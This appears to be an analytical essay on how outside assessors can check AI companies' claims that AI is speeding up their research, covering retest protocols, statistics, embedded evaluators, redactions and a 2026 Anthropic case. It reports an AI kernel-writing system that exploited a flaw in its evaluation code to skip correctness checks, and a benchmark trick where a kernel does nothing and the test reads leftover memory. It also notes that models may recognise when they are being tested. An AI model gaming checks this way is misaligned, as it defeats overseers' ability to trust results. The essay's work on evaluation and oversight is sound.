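In 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, organised a far larger attempt: a 19-day event to check papers from ICML, another leading machine learning conference. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one false or contested claim in 23%. It counted 266 papers as fully reproduced. Separate teams got conflicting results for 242 papers, and many of the tests were smaller than the original experiments. The results are useful for picking papers for closer study, but a single agent's verdict on one paper is weak evidence.

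Agents would be most useful for checking a company's arithmetic. They should come from a different developer than the company under review, to avoid shared blind spots. They should also have read-only access, as the AI reviewers had in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), so they can't alter the files they check.

### Secret data and scarce hardware

Committees have found ways to review material that authors can't publish. The *Call for Artifacts* for ACM CAIS, a 2026 conference on AI agents, allows proprietary models and forbids reviewers to publish or keep any part of what they receive. SPLASH, a programming conference, asks authors to supply substitute data when all the data behind a major claim is private. The 2026 *Call for Artifacts* for SIGCOMM, a networking conference, recommends a recorded demonstration for experiments that take more than 24 hours or need data the authors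 can't share. A recording is the weakest of these options because the authors choose what to film.

Reviewers who lack the hardware can log in to the authors' machines. D'Elia and colleagues note that some artifacts can be evaluated only this way, and that doing so raises doubts about objectivity. An assessor of an AI company will nearly always be in this position.

Committees also let authors propose which claims to test, and reviewers sometimes ask why the proposal leaves out an important part of the paper. For a threshold claim, the assessor, rather than the company, should choose what to test.

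### A speed-up that vanished

In February 2025 the start-up Sakana AI announced the "AI CUDA Engineer", a system that used language models to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run calculations on Nvidia chips. Sakana claimed its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard ones. Faster kernels make AI training cheaper, so this was a claim about AI speeding up AI research.

Sakana's speed-up claim collapsed within days, after outsiders ran the kernels it had published. One user measured a threefold slowdown where Sakana had reported a speed-up, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*. Another found that the system had exploited a memory flaw in Sakana's evaluation code, which let some kernels skip the correctness check. Sakana acknowledged the flaw and thanked the user who had found it. *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes a similar trick,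 in which a kernel does nothing and the test reads an answer left in memory.

Re-running Sakana's own test would probably have confirmed the false result, because the fault was in the test. Outsiders found the fault because they had the kernels and ran their own checks on them.

### Three levels for a threshold claim

An assessor can re-run a company's evidence at three levels, each less dependent on the company than the one before. The times are rough estimates.

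| | Re-analysis | Retest | Independent repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | The assessor re-runs the company's analysis on its frozen data | The assessor runs the company's model on new tasks, inside the company's systems | An outside team repeats the finding with its own tasks, staff and budget |
| Inputs | Data file with a published hash, analysis code, registered plan | The model version that staff use, its usual tools, chips, new tasks, full logs | Access to the model, rented chips, hired researchers, new tasks |
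| Time | Two people for about 20 hours each | About three months | About a year |
| Passes if | The assessor gets the same numbers and verdict without changing the analysis | The new tasks give the same verdict under a rule fixed beforehand | The team's own estimate gives the same verdict and is precise enough to have contradicted it |
| A pass does not show | That the data are complete and true, or the method sound | That the company's progress sped up, or that the model can handle work lasting months | That the effect was equally large inside the company |

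The 5% rule would be too loose for a re-analysis. If a company reports a ratio of 2.05 and the assessor gets 1.96, the numbers differ by less than 5% but fall on opposite sides of a threshold of 2. The same data and code should give the same number, apart from rounding and any random sampling in the analysis.

The assessor should also record every repair. Wu and colleagues grade repairs from installing missing software to changing the experiment itself, and withhold the "Functional" and "Reusable" badges if the experiment had to be changed. Likewise, a company's analysis can pass if the assessor has to correct a file name, but not if they have to change how it dates the models.

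An independent repeat could test a claim that AI triples researchers' output. The assessor hires researchers from outside the company, randomly assigns them to work with or without the model, and measures how much the model raises their output. A result of 2.6 times, with a range of 1.9 to 3.6, would be consistent with the claim. A range of 1 to 9 would also be consistent with it, but that range includes no uplift at all, so the assessor has to set a maximum width in advance. The repeat would still need the company's permission to use an unreleased model.

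### A protocol for the retest

Suppose a company claims that its newest internal model cannot yet replace its researchers. The assessor and the company agree on the following rules before testing begins.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Tasks | 24 unpublished research problems, two from each of 12 areas of the company's work. The assessor writes them and keeps them secret until the test |
| Runs | Five per task, each from a fresh start. All of them count |
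| Budget | 40 chip-hours and five days per attempt. On six random tasks, the assessor adds runs with twice the budget to see whether scores are still rising; these don't affect the verdict |
| Human comparison | Two experienced researchers per task, with the same budget. They may use an older coding agent but not the tested model |
| Permitted tools | Whatever staff normally give the model, including web access. Engineers may repair machines but not give research advice, and they log every repair |
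| Check on the systems | A public model attempts four tasks both at the company and on the assessor's machines. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, testing stops until someone finds out why |
| Scoring | Two experts grade each result from 0 to 100 without knowing who or what produced it. If they differ by more than 20 points, a third grades it and the middle grade counts |
| Disputes with the company | The company may challenge a task as faulty until anyone sees the scores. A panel of three decides: one member chosen by each side, and one by both. Later objections go in the report but don't change the verdict |
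| Decision | The model falls short if the whole 95% range for its average gap to the researchers is below −15 points. It matches them if the whole range is above −15. Otherwise the result is unresolved |

An odd number of judges prevents ties. In a guide for committee chairs, Pirelli recommends assigning four evaluators to each artifact so that, if one drops out, the remaining three can still reach a majority decision.

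The number of tasks matters more than the number of runs. With T tasks, R model runs per task and H human researchers per task, the uncertainty in the average gap is

standard error = √((d² + m² ÷ R + h² ÷ H) ÷ T)

Here d is how much the true gap varies between tasks, m is how much the model's score varies between runs of one task, and h is how much researchers' scores vary on one task. If each is 20 points, the protocol's standard error is √((400 + 80 + 200) ÷ 24), or about 5.3 points. The 95% range extends about two standard errors either way, so the margin is about 11 points.

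| Tasks | Runs per task | Margin with two researchers per task |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | ±22 points |
| 8 | 5 | ±18 |
| 8 | 20 | ±18 |
| 24 | 1 | ±13 |
| 24 | 5 | ±11 |
| 24 | 20 | ±10 |
| 96 | 5 | ±5 |

Extra runs reduce only the noise in the model's own scores. With eight tasks, even unlimited runs would leave a margin of about 17 points, because the eight might suit the model unusually well or badly. If the model scores 30 points below the researchers on average, 24 tasks with five runs each give a range of −41 to −19, which supports the company's claim. Eight tasks give a range of −48 to −12, which leaves the claim unresolved.

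The formula assumes that the tasks are independent. If both tasks in each of the 12 areas always showed the same gap, the margin would rise from 11 to 13 points. With only four areas of six tasks each, it could reach 21 points. An assessor who writes 24 variations on one problem therefore has much less evidence than 24 independent tasks would provide.

The human attempts would account for most of the cost. At TasteVal's average prices per attempt, the 48 human attempts would cost about $438,000 and the 120 standard model runs about $34,000, not including pay for writing or grading the tasks. But the model's scores would mean little without the human comparison.

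### What can stand in for a full training run

No assessor can repeat the training of a frontier model. It would take thousands of chips for months, and the company would have to hand over its data and methods. When authors objected to the cost of computing in 2019, Pineau and colleagues replied that others had reproduced AlphaGo and BERT within months of their release. That reply doesn't apply to a model whose data and methods are secret. A repeat also wouldn't produce an identical model, because small differences between machines add up over a long run and staff often step in along the way.

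Conferences accept smaller versions of long experiments, and an assessor can too. If a company says its new training recipe needs a third of the compute of the old one, the assessor can have the company train small models with both recipes, at 1/1,000, 1/300 and 1/100 of the full compute. The six runs together would use about 3% of the compute of one full run.

Three sizes are needed because a gain can shrink as models grow. Suppose the new recipe saves a factor of 3.1 at the smallest size, 2.6 at the middle one and 2.2 at the largest. The gain falls by about 15% each time compute roughly triples. Reaching the full run takes a little more than four further increases of that size, so if the pattern continued, the full run's gain would be only about 1.1. If the three small gains were all close to 3, the company's claim would be much more believable, though still an extrapolation.

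The assessor can also check that the full run happened as logged. Companies save copies of a model during training, so the assessor can pick one at random, have the company repeat the next few hours of training, and compare the result with the next saved copy. Testing several saved copies on new tasks would show whether the model's abilities grew as the company reported.

Small runs can't reveal abilities that appear only in large models. They also can't show who or what came up with the recipe.

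## Giving outside assessors confidential access

To re-run a company's analysis or test its unreleased models, an assessor needs material that the company won't publish, so everyone else has to rely on the assessor's word. How much they should trust it depends on the terms of access, including what the assessor may see, who chose and pays the assessor, and who can cut passages from the report.

### From ten days of testing to a desk in the office

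Until recently, outsiders often tested a model only once it was finished, shortly before release. METR's September 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 used more internal information. METR (2026) could use the model and read its reasoning for ten business days, but it judged the model's research abilities mainly from what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR worked without pay. It drafted a summary, which Anthropic could edit, and approved the final text for Anthropic's system card.

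Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the finished model is not enough. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. The first reason is especially relevant to research automation.

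Apollo, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants companies to host embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. An embedded evaluator who notices an odd figure in the compute records can ask the person who entered it. According to GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, this arrangement can also be more secure than giving outsiders deep remote access. GovAI recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter.

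Frequent reports matter because findings go out of date quickly. In November 2026, METR published its judgement of the models Anthropic had on 15 July. If Anthropic's effective compute was growing 81-fold a year, the doubled pace in its policy's worked example, it would have grown almost fourfold by publication. Even a quarterly report would come out after threefold growth if it used three-month-old data.

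### What each level of assurance allows

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit justifies. At low levels, assessors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the whole company. The last column of the table below applies the levels to threshold claims.

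| Level | Status in January 2026 | What the assessor could conclude about a threshold claim |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI | If the company's information is accurate, this model has not crossed the threshold |
| AAL-2 | A near-term goal for the most advanced companies | Non-public records from across the company support its claim, though some of its statements remain unchecked |
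| AAL-3 | Not yet feasible | The claim survives checks on most of what the company said, but a serious deception is still possible |
| AAL-4 | Not yet feasible | The company has not deceived the assessor in any way that would change the verdict |

A claim that a model can't replace researchers might need only AAL-1, because assessors can test that model. A claim about the pace of research needs at least AAL-2, because the pace depends on staff, compute and a series of models. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic covered all of these, so its scope was closer to AAL-2. However, METR still depended on Anthropic for most of its information.

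To reach AAL-4, an assessor would have to rule out a hidden model or a second set of records. The hardware checks that Baker and colleagues describe might eventually help with this.

The paper also recommends that a conclusion lapse automatically when a key assumption behind it no longer holds. For example, a verdict of "not crossed" might lapse when staff receive a stronger model. Several of the authors work for organisations that assess AI companies and would gain from more auditing. This doesn't make the levels less useful, but somebody else should probably decide how much auditing the industry needs.

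### Who decides when to look

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the AI developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, sets out a more cautious view. It gives outsiders three functions: confirming the developer's own tests, trying different methods, and supplying expertise or staff that the developer lacks. Developers choose the timing and depth that they think will produce the most meaningful results.

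There is a reasonable case for this. Developers know their systems best, few outside organisations can do the work, and repeating every test would be expensive and might expose secrets. The Forum suggests concentrating on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold, such as a finding that a model falls just short of a threshold for autonomous AI research.

However, outsiders may not know which results are close to a threshold. For example, readers of the public version of Anthropic's August risk report could not tell how much its estimate of the speed-up needed checking.

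Once Anthropic crosses the research threshold, its policy requires it to have an outsider review any risk report whose public version omits important information. But Anthropic decides whether it has crossed the threshold, and the reviewer is entitled to a report, which may not include the underlying records.

Anthropic has gone further than this in practice. METR reviewed Anthropic's February and August reports before the company declared its threshold met. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report for the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which also covered the redactions in the public version.

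### What the companies have agreed to

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar pledge. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

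Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". The companies feared that evaluators might take secrets to rivals, and the measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Anthropic acknowledged that it approves reports from new evaluators, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026).

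Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that METR's team had started work. The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The terms appear in a Ukrainian news article, Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. The company can't veto publication but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand.

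OpenAI announced four partners in November: METR, Apollo, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. It published the terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce describes its own terms in detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

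| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Six weeks from early December | Four months |
| Access | Laptops, office space and internal tools, roughly matching those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected alignment tests; transcripts; safety documents | Selected models, released and unreleased; training data; monitoring records; conversations with researchers |
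| What the company may redact | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Further limit on publication | No veto | No results about internal-only models | Nothing learned in staff conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
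| What the assessor may disclose about the limits | Whether the redactions were justified | Which requests OpenAI refused, and how the restrictions affected the conclusions | How redactions affected the conclusions, and any refusal to confirm a statement |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes the pilots and the choice of partners. OpenAI presents the pilots as fulfilling the White House accord. That claim is plausible if the accord requires only a partnership with outside evaluators.

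A short pilot lets both sides find practical problems before the company gives outsiders more access. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow theirs with a broader assessment in early 2027. But the ban on results about internal-only models would seriously hinder checking a threshold claim, since these are often the models that matter most.

Apollo's rule on staff conversations would also cause difficulty. It protects employees from misquotation and makes the company answerable for what it confirms. But an assessor trying to find out who had the idea for an advance may have little evidence beyond researchers' memories. The company could keep the researchers' accounts out of the report by declining to confirm them, though Apollo could tell readers that the company had declined.

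Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement. Apollo soon needed that right. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which could prevent Apollo from determining whether models can act against users.

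METR's general approach, set out in October, allows METR to tell readers that a company has redacted a report and whether any finding depends significantly on what is missing. This makes a redacted report more trustworthy, because readers know that the gaps exist. In METR's autumn assessment, however, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. That is much broader than the categories Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier for embedded evaluators, so readers need to know which agreement covers a report.

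Google and Meta also joined Anthropic and OpenAI in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk from AI agents inside the companies. Apart from exceptions marked in the text, none of the four had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions. But Anthropic redacted a lot from the autumn assessment, so evidence about the pace of research may be unusually hard to publish.

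### Publishing the evidence or only the verdict

Cotra, who works at METR, argues that assessors should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outside scientists would still have to trust an assessor not to lie, but they could judge the difficult questions for themselves, and they have less to gain from fast progress than company staff do. Companies would also learn how their rivals handle safety problems, which is hard to do in private because of legal and social barriers.

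Cotra also wants the evidence made public so that people can judge the assessors. If an assessor publishes only a verdict, readers would find it very hard to tell whether the assessor was careful or too friendly to the company. If assessors have to explain their evidence and methods, a company gains less by picking a lenient one. Cotra accepts some limits on what is published. METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face included an appendix on methods, but METR did not publish its prompts or code.

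Companies reply that some evidence would help rivals move faster or be useful to malicious actors. Anthropic wants to give evaluators deep access and have them publish reasoned conclusions, with whatever evidence they can safely share. There is a safety reason for withholding some evidence, since publishing a method that doubled one company's pace could spread the dangers of rapid progress to others. But the company also profits from secrecy, and readers can't tell whether a particular redaction was made for safety or commercial reasons. Reuters adds that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk.

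Cotra's argument is therefore stronger for some kinds of evidence than for others. Rivals can make their own AI agents safer if a company publishes how it monitors its agents, but they can also speed up their own research if it publishes the workflow that sped up its progress. It makes sense to publish monitoring methods by default and let assessors see research workflows in confidence.

A second assessor could examine the same confidential material and record a verdict before seeing the first assessor's. If the two disagreed, readers would learn that the evidence was open to interpretation. This would test the assessors' judgement, but it would not involve the outside scientists, as Cotra wants.

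There is also a case for showing the evidence only to a government. Officials can handle secrets and don't sell competing products, and a government can pay its own experts. With the right laws, it could demand access and order a company to stop, which no nonprofit can do. Amodei's pledge cites a similar arrangement in banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside bank employees.

The comparison is weaker where a company may refuse. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. Brundage and colleagues warn against relying entirely on governments to have enough expertise, staff and speed. A government might also keep an unwelcome finding quiet, for example if it wants the country's companies to stay ahead. Confidential access for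 officials is valuable, but the public would still need a published verdict from someone else.

### Threats to independence

An assessor can depend on a company without taking its money. Donations fund METR, but companies have given it model access and tokens (the units in which they charge for using a model). METR uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so losing them would make its other work harder. It tries to reduce conflicts of interest and promises to disclose any that remain.

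Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for financial auditors, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated.

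METR's record is some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly. After reviewing Anthropic's February report on automated research, METR wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR later questioned Anthropic's verdict on its July models. The objection about authority is harder to answer, since METR can publish criticism but can't compel Anthropic to act on it or to keep giving METR access. In an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it audited companies or provided meaningful oversight.

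Larger firms have more staff but may have other commercial interests. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has reason to want AI companies to do well. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally, but acknowledges there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. An industry-wide fund that companies had to pay into would make an assessor's next contract depend less on its verdict.

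Assessors may also hope to work for the company later, or to sell it their business. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal is somewhat reassuring, but such an offer during an assessment would still be a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between assessors and AI companies in either direction. OpenAI's protocols also include conflict disclosures and waiting periods.

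A company that chooses its own assessor can look for the most lenient one. Suppose three candidates each have a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a company that has crossed its threshold. If their errors are independent and the company can hear all their preliminary views before hiring one, the chance that at least one would clear it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to prevent this. Having a separate body assign the assessor would prevent it more reliably.

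They also want a body to oversee the assessors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The new body could withdraw an assessor's accreditation, and a government would approve its standards. It would help with lenient assessors, but not with companies that refuse assessors' requests, unless it could also penalise those companies. Until someone can penalise refusals, the best safeguard is probably a public record of every refusal, which Transluce has promised.

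Companies have reason to worry about giving outsiders access, because each outsider who knows a secret could leak it. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they got no sensitive information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. Keeping the evidence on the company's premises would reduce the risk further, but the assessor would then rely on the company's equipment.

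### How to judge an outside assessment

A report by an outside assessor should answer these questions:

- Which models, records and employees did the assessor ask for, and what did the company refuse?
- Did the assessor test the models that the company's researchers use, and could it publish the results?
- Who chose the assessor, and could the company reject individual members of the team?
- Who paid for the work, and what else did the company provide, such as computing power, model access or office space?
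- Do the assessors or their employer have other business with the company, own shares in it, or have close personal ties to its staff? How soon may they take a job there?
- Who chose the questions, the method and the decision rule, and did they do so before seeing the results?
- Which statements by the company did the assessor accept without checking?
- What could the company redact, did the conclusions depend on what it removed, and did the assessor consider the redactions justified?
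- Could the company delay or block the report, or end the assessor's access because of a finding?
- Who received the complete version, and can they make the company act on it?
- What date do the data go up to, when did the report come out, and what change would make its conclusion out of date?

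## A worked case: Anthropic's threshold in 2026

In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. On 10 November, it announced that its research threshold had been met. METR spent most of the time in between examining the company's internal data, so outsiders can compare what Anthropic announced with what METR saw.

### The August risk report

The private version of Anthropic's August risk report was less definite than the public one. It put the central estimate just below 2 and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR redid part of the calculation. According to Brinsa, one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. At that pace, a company would make 11 days less than two years of its former progress in one year. In the worked example in Anthropic's policy, effective compute would grow about 76-fold at a factor of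 1.97, compared with 81-fold at a factor of 2. No existing measure of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish the two, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public wording was defensible as a best guess, but a reader who knew of the company's doubts might have started preparing in August. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

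In its review of the risk report, published on 5 November, METR referred to the company's "early warning threshold". An early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low, so METR could think that the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the threshold and still agree that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

### Eleven weeks of access

METR's main investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, or about 28 weeks of one person's work.

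METR had records of how staff used AI, as well as the benchmark scores, staffing data and interviews with about 15 employees. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, METR also lists metrics from pretraining (the first and broadest stage of training) and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), the training compute spent in each domain, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI sped up its work, and forecasts for a future model. METR also learned when Anthropic deployed each model internally, so it could put unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones.

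Brinsa reports that this access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on scores that Anthropic had measured and could not directly observe how the models handled messy research work.

That was a reasonable choice for a small team with 11 weeks, since testing the newest model reveals little about how fast a company has progressed over two and a half years. Still, running one or two benchmarks on a single unreleased model would have taken little time and shown whether the team could reproduce Anthropic's scores.

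### What the index showed

METR's main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in the models' scores, not the choice of models or the assumption about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed. That assumption affects how many index points a gain near the top of the scale is worth. Under other assumptions the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the low estimates can't be dismissed for poor fit.

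Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, and Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, in which case some of the apparent doubling is not real. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case 1.4 is probably too low.

The newest internal models strengthened the evidence for a lasting change. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had estimated a factor of at least 1.5 in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card about six weeks earlier, and about 1.7 in the card for one of its smaller Haiku models. Including the internal models makes it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, with the first Mythos model, and then continued at the old rate, as one still could from the public models alone.

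However, the jump may account for part of the increase. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of forum comments, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways. One version, with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fits the data well. Two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points. dprkay believes they are other versions of the same underlying models. If so, they provide less evidence about the trend than two separate models would.

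Outsiders can also compare the graph with figures that Anthropic published in April. dprkay puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year. Dividing this by 1.9 gives an earlier pace of about 15 points a year, close to the 14.8 to 15.7 that Anthropic reported. Anthropic also reported 29.6 points a year after a break at Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out at the end of September 2025. If the scale has not changed, the pace over the whole year was about the same as over its first half.

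This suggests that the doubling lasted, but there is no sign in the index that progress was still speeding up. The second point matters because Anthropic's threshold also requires that the trend seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

### The team's judgement

Most of the METR team agreed that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. They based this partly on evidence which Anthropic did not allow METR to publish. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the full case is stronger than the public one. That may be right, but readers cannot confirm it.

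Well-specified tasks are those that a computer or a language model can grade. METR warned that messier work might not have sped up as much. Anthropic's threshold refers to overall capabilities, so doubled progress on gradable tasks meets it only if other work has sped up as much or matters little to those capabilities.

METR's understanding was that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", early indications that it might soon. One of the two ways to meet the threshold is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all its researchers, and on this evidence they were not close. The case that Anthropic crossed the threshold therefore depends on the other way, the pace of progress.

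### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR's estimate for October 2026, that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, was very uncertain. METR also thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the speed-up began.

Staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. The roughly twelvefold uplift that staff reported came from informal Slack polls in October, in which employees used emoji reactions to vote on how much faster the best internal model made their work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

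In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests a different cause: Anthropic may have begun large-scale training for reasoning later than OpenAI did. The pace of the whole field roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but nostalgebraist attributes that change mainly to OpenAI. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled, a change visible even in Epoch's public index. Each company has therefore sped up once. Nobody credited AI coding agents with the 2024 speed-up, because the agents were not good enough at the time.

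This fits METR's view that AI was not the only cause in late 2025. It is harder to explain why the pace stayed high in 2026. A better training method could have made Anthropic's trend steeper but still straight, with little help from AI. If AI is the main cause, Anthropic's progress should keep speeding up as its models improve, and OpenAI's should speed up a second time once its own models help enough. If nostalgebraist is right, both companies' trends should stay fairly straight unless something else changes. The reinforcement learning data that METR saw might help settle the question sooner, but outsiders would need to see it.

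Tadepalli objects less drastically that growth in the compute used for research reduces AI's share to below half. This may not affect whether the threshold is met, because Anthropic's policy requires only that automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling. A share of 80% would clearly be enough, and 45% might be too. Nostalgebraist's explanation is a bigger challenge because it leaves AI with little or no role. Even then, Anthropic could reply that automation remains a plausible explanation, so the condition is easy to meet.

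### What the redactions left out

The threshold's acceleration test has three main conditions, and the redactions affect them unequally.

| Condition | METR's view | What readers can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is twice as fast as before | Probably about twice as fast on well-specified tasks | The index graph, with results under other assumptions |
| AI plausibly caused much of the increase | Perhaps 80% | A few staff remarks and informal polls |
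| The trend seems likely to bring more acceleration | No bottleneck found that would prevent it | The conclusion, but not the full analysis |

Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the continuing speed-up to AI, along with a wide range of other evidence for the speed-up. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers can therefore debate the pace in some detail, but for the other two conditions they must rely almost entirely on METR's conclusions.

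Anthropic said it withheld the missing details because they could help other developers go faster. On 15 October, it had already named compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive data. It had also said that it wanted evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. METR's access brought evaluators closer to that level of understanding, but the public learned much less.

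Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, responded on X, agreeing with many of METR's conclusions and saying that the size of AI's effect on research was hard to determine. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them on the same grounds.

METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". METR also found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they protected, so readers can't always know what kind of evidence is missing.

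Anthropic's reason is convincing for withholding a training method or a forecast of how good the next model will be, but weaker for withholding a simple tally. METR could have listed the pieces of hidden evidence by broad type and counted how many pointed to a doubling, pointed away from one, or were unclear. That would have shown readers whether the hidden evidence mostly agreed while revealing very little to a rival.

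### Four statements about one threshold

Anthropic made three more statements about the threshold in early November, all within nine days.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Subject | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | Effect of AI on the pace of research, for the models of 15 July | Less than a factor of 2 |
| 2 November | Amended securities filing | The company in the near future | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
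| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | That model | Not met |
| 10 November | Amended securities filing | The company's overall pace and its future models | Met |

All four can be true. The August statement is more than two months older than the others, and Anthropic built stronger models in the meantime. The Mythos 5.2 verdict covers a single model, while the filings cover the whole company.

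The two filings are harder to reconcile because an expected doubling also counts. If Anthropic had thought on 2 November that a doubling was likely, and the other conditions held, it would already have met the threshold. The phrase "may imminently meet" therefore makes sense only if Anthropic still considered a doubling possible but not likely, or had not finished assessing the other conditions. By 10 November, it had reached a different conclusion.

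METR's assessment came out between the two filings and may have influenced the decision. Anthropic's results for newer models, or an internal review that finished around the same time, may also have influenced it. The policy doesn't specify how likely a doubling must be before the company "expects" it, so outsiders can't tell whether the evidence changed or only Anthropic's interpretation of it.

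The documents also had different purposes. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, and Chan and Huamani reported that the sale could be the largest of its kind ever. Investors can sue a company that doesn't warn them about a serious risk, so filings tend to mention risks early. A system card describes one model to the people who will use it. Both documents can be accurate, but someone who read only the Mythos 5.2 card could easily conclude that Anthropic was still below its threshold.

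### Had Anthropic already crossed?

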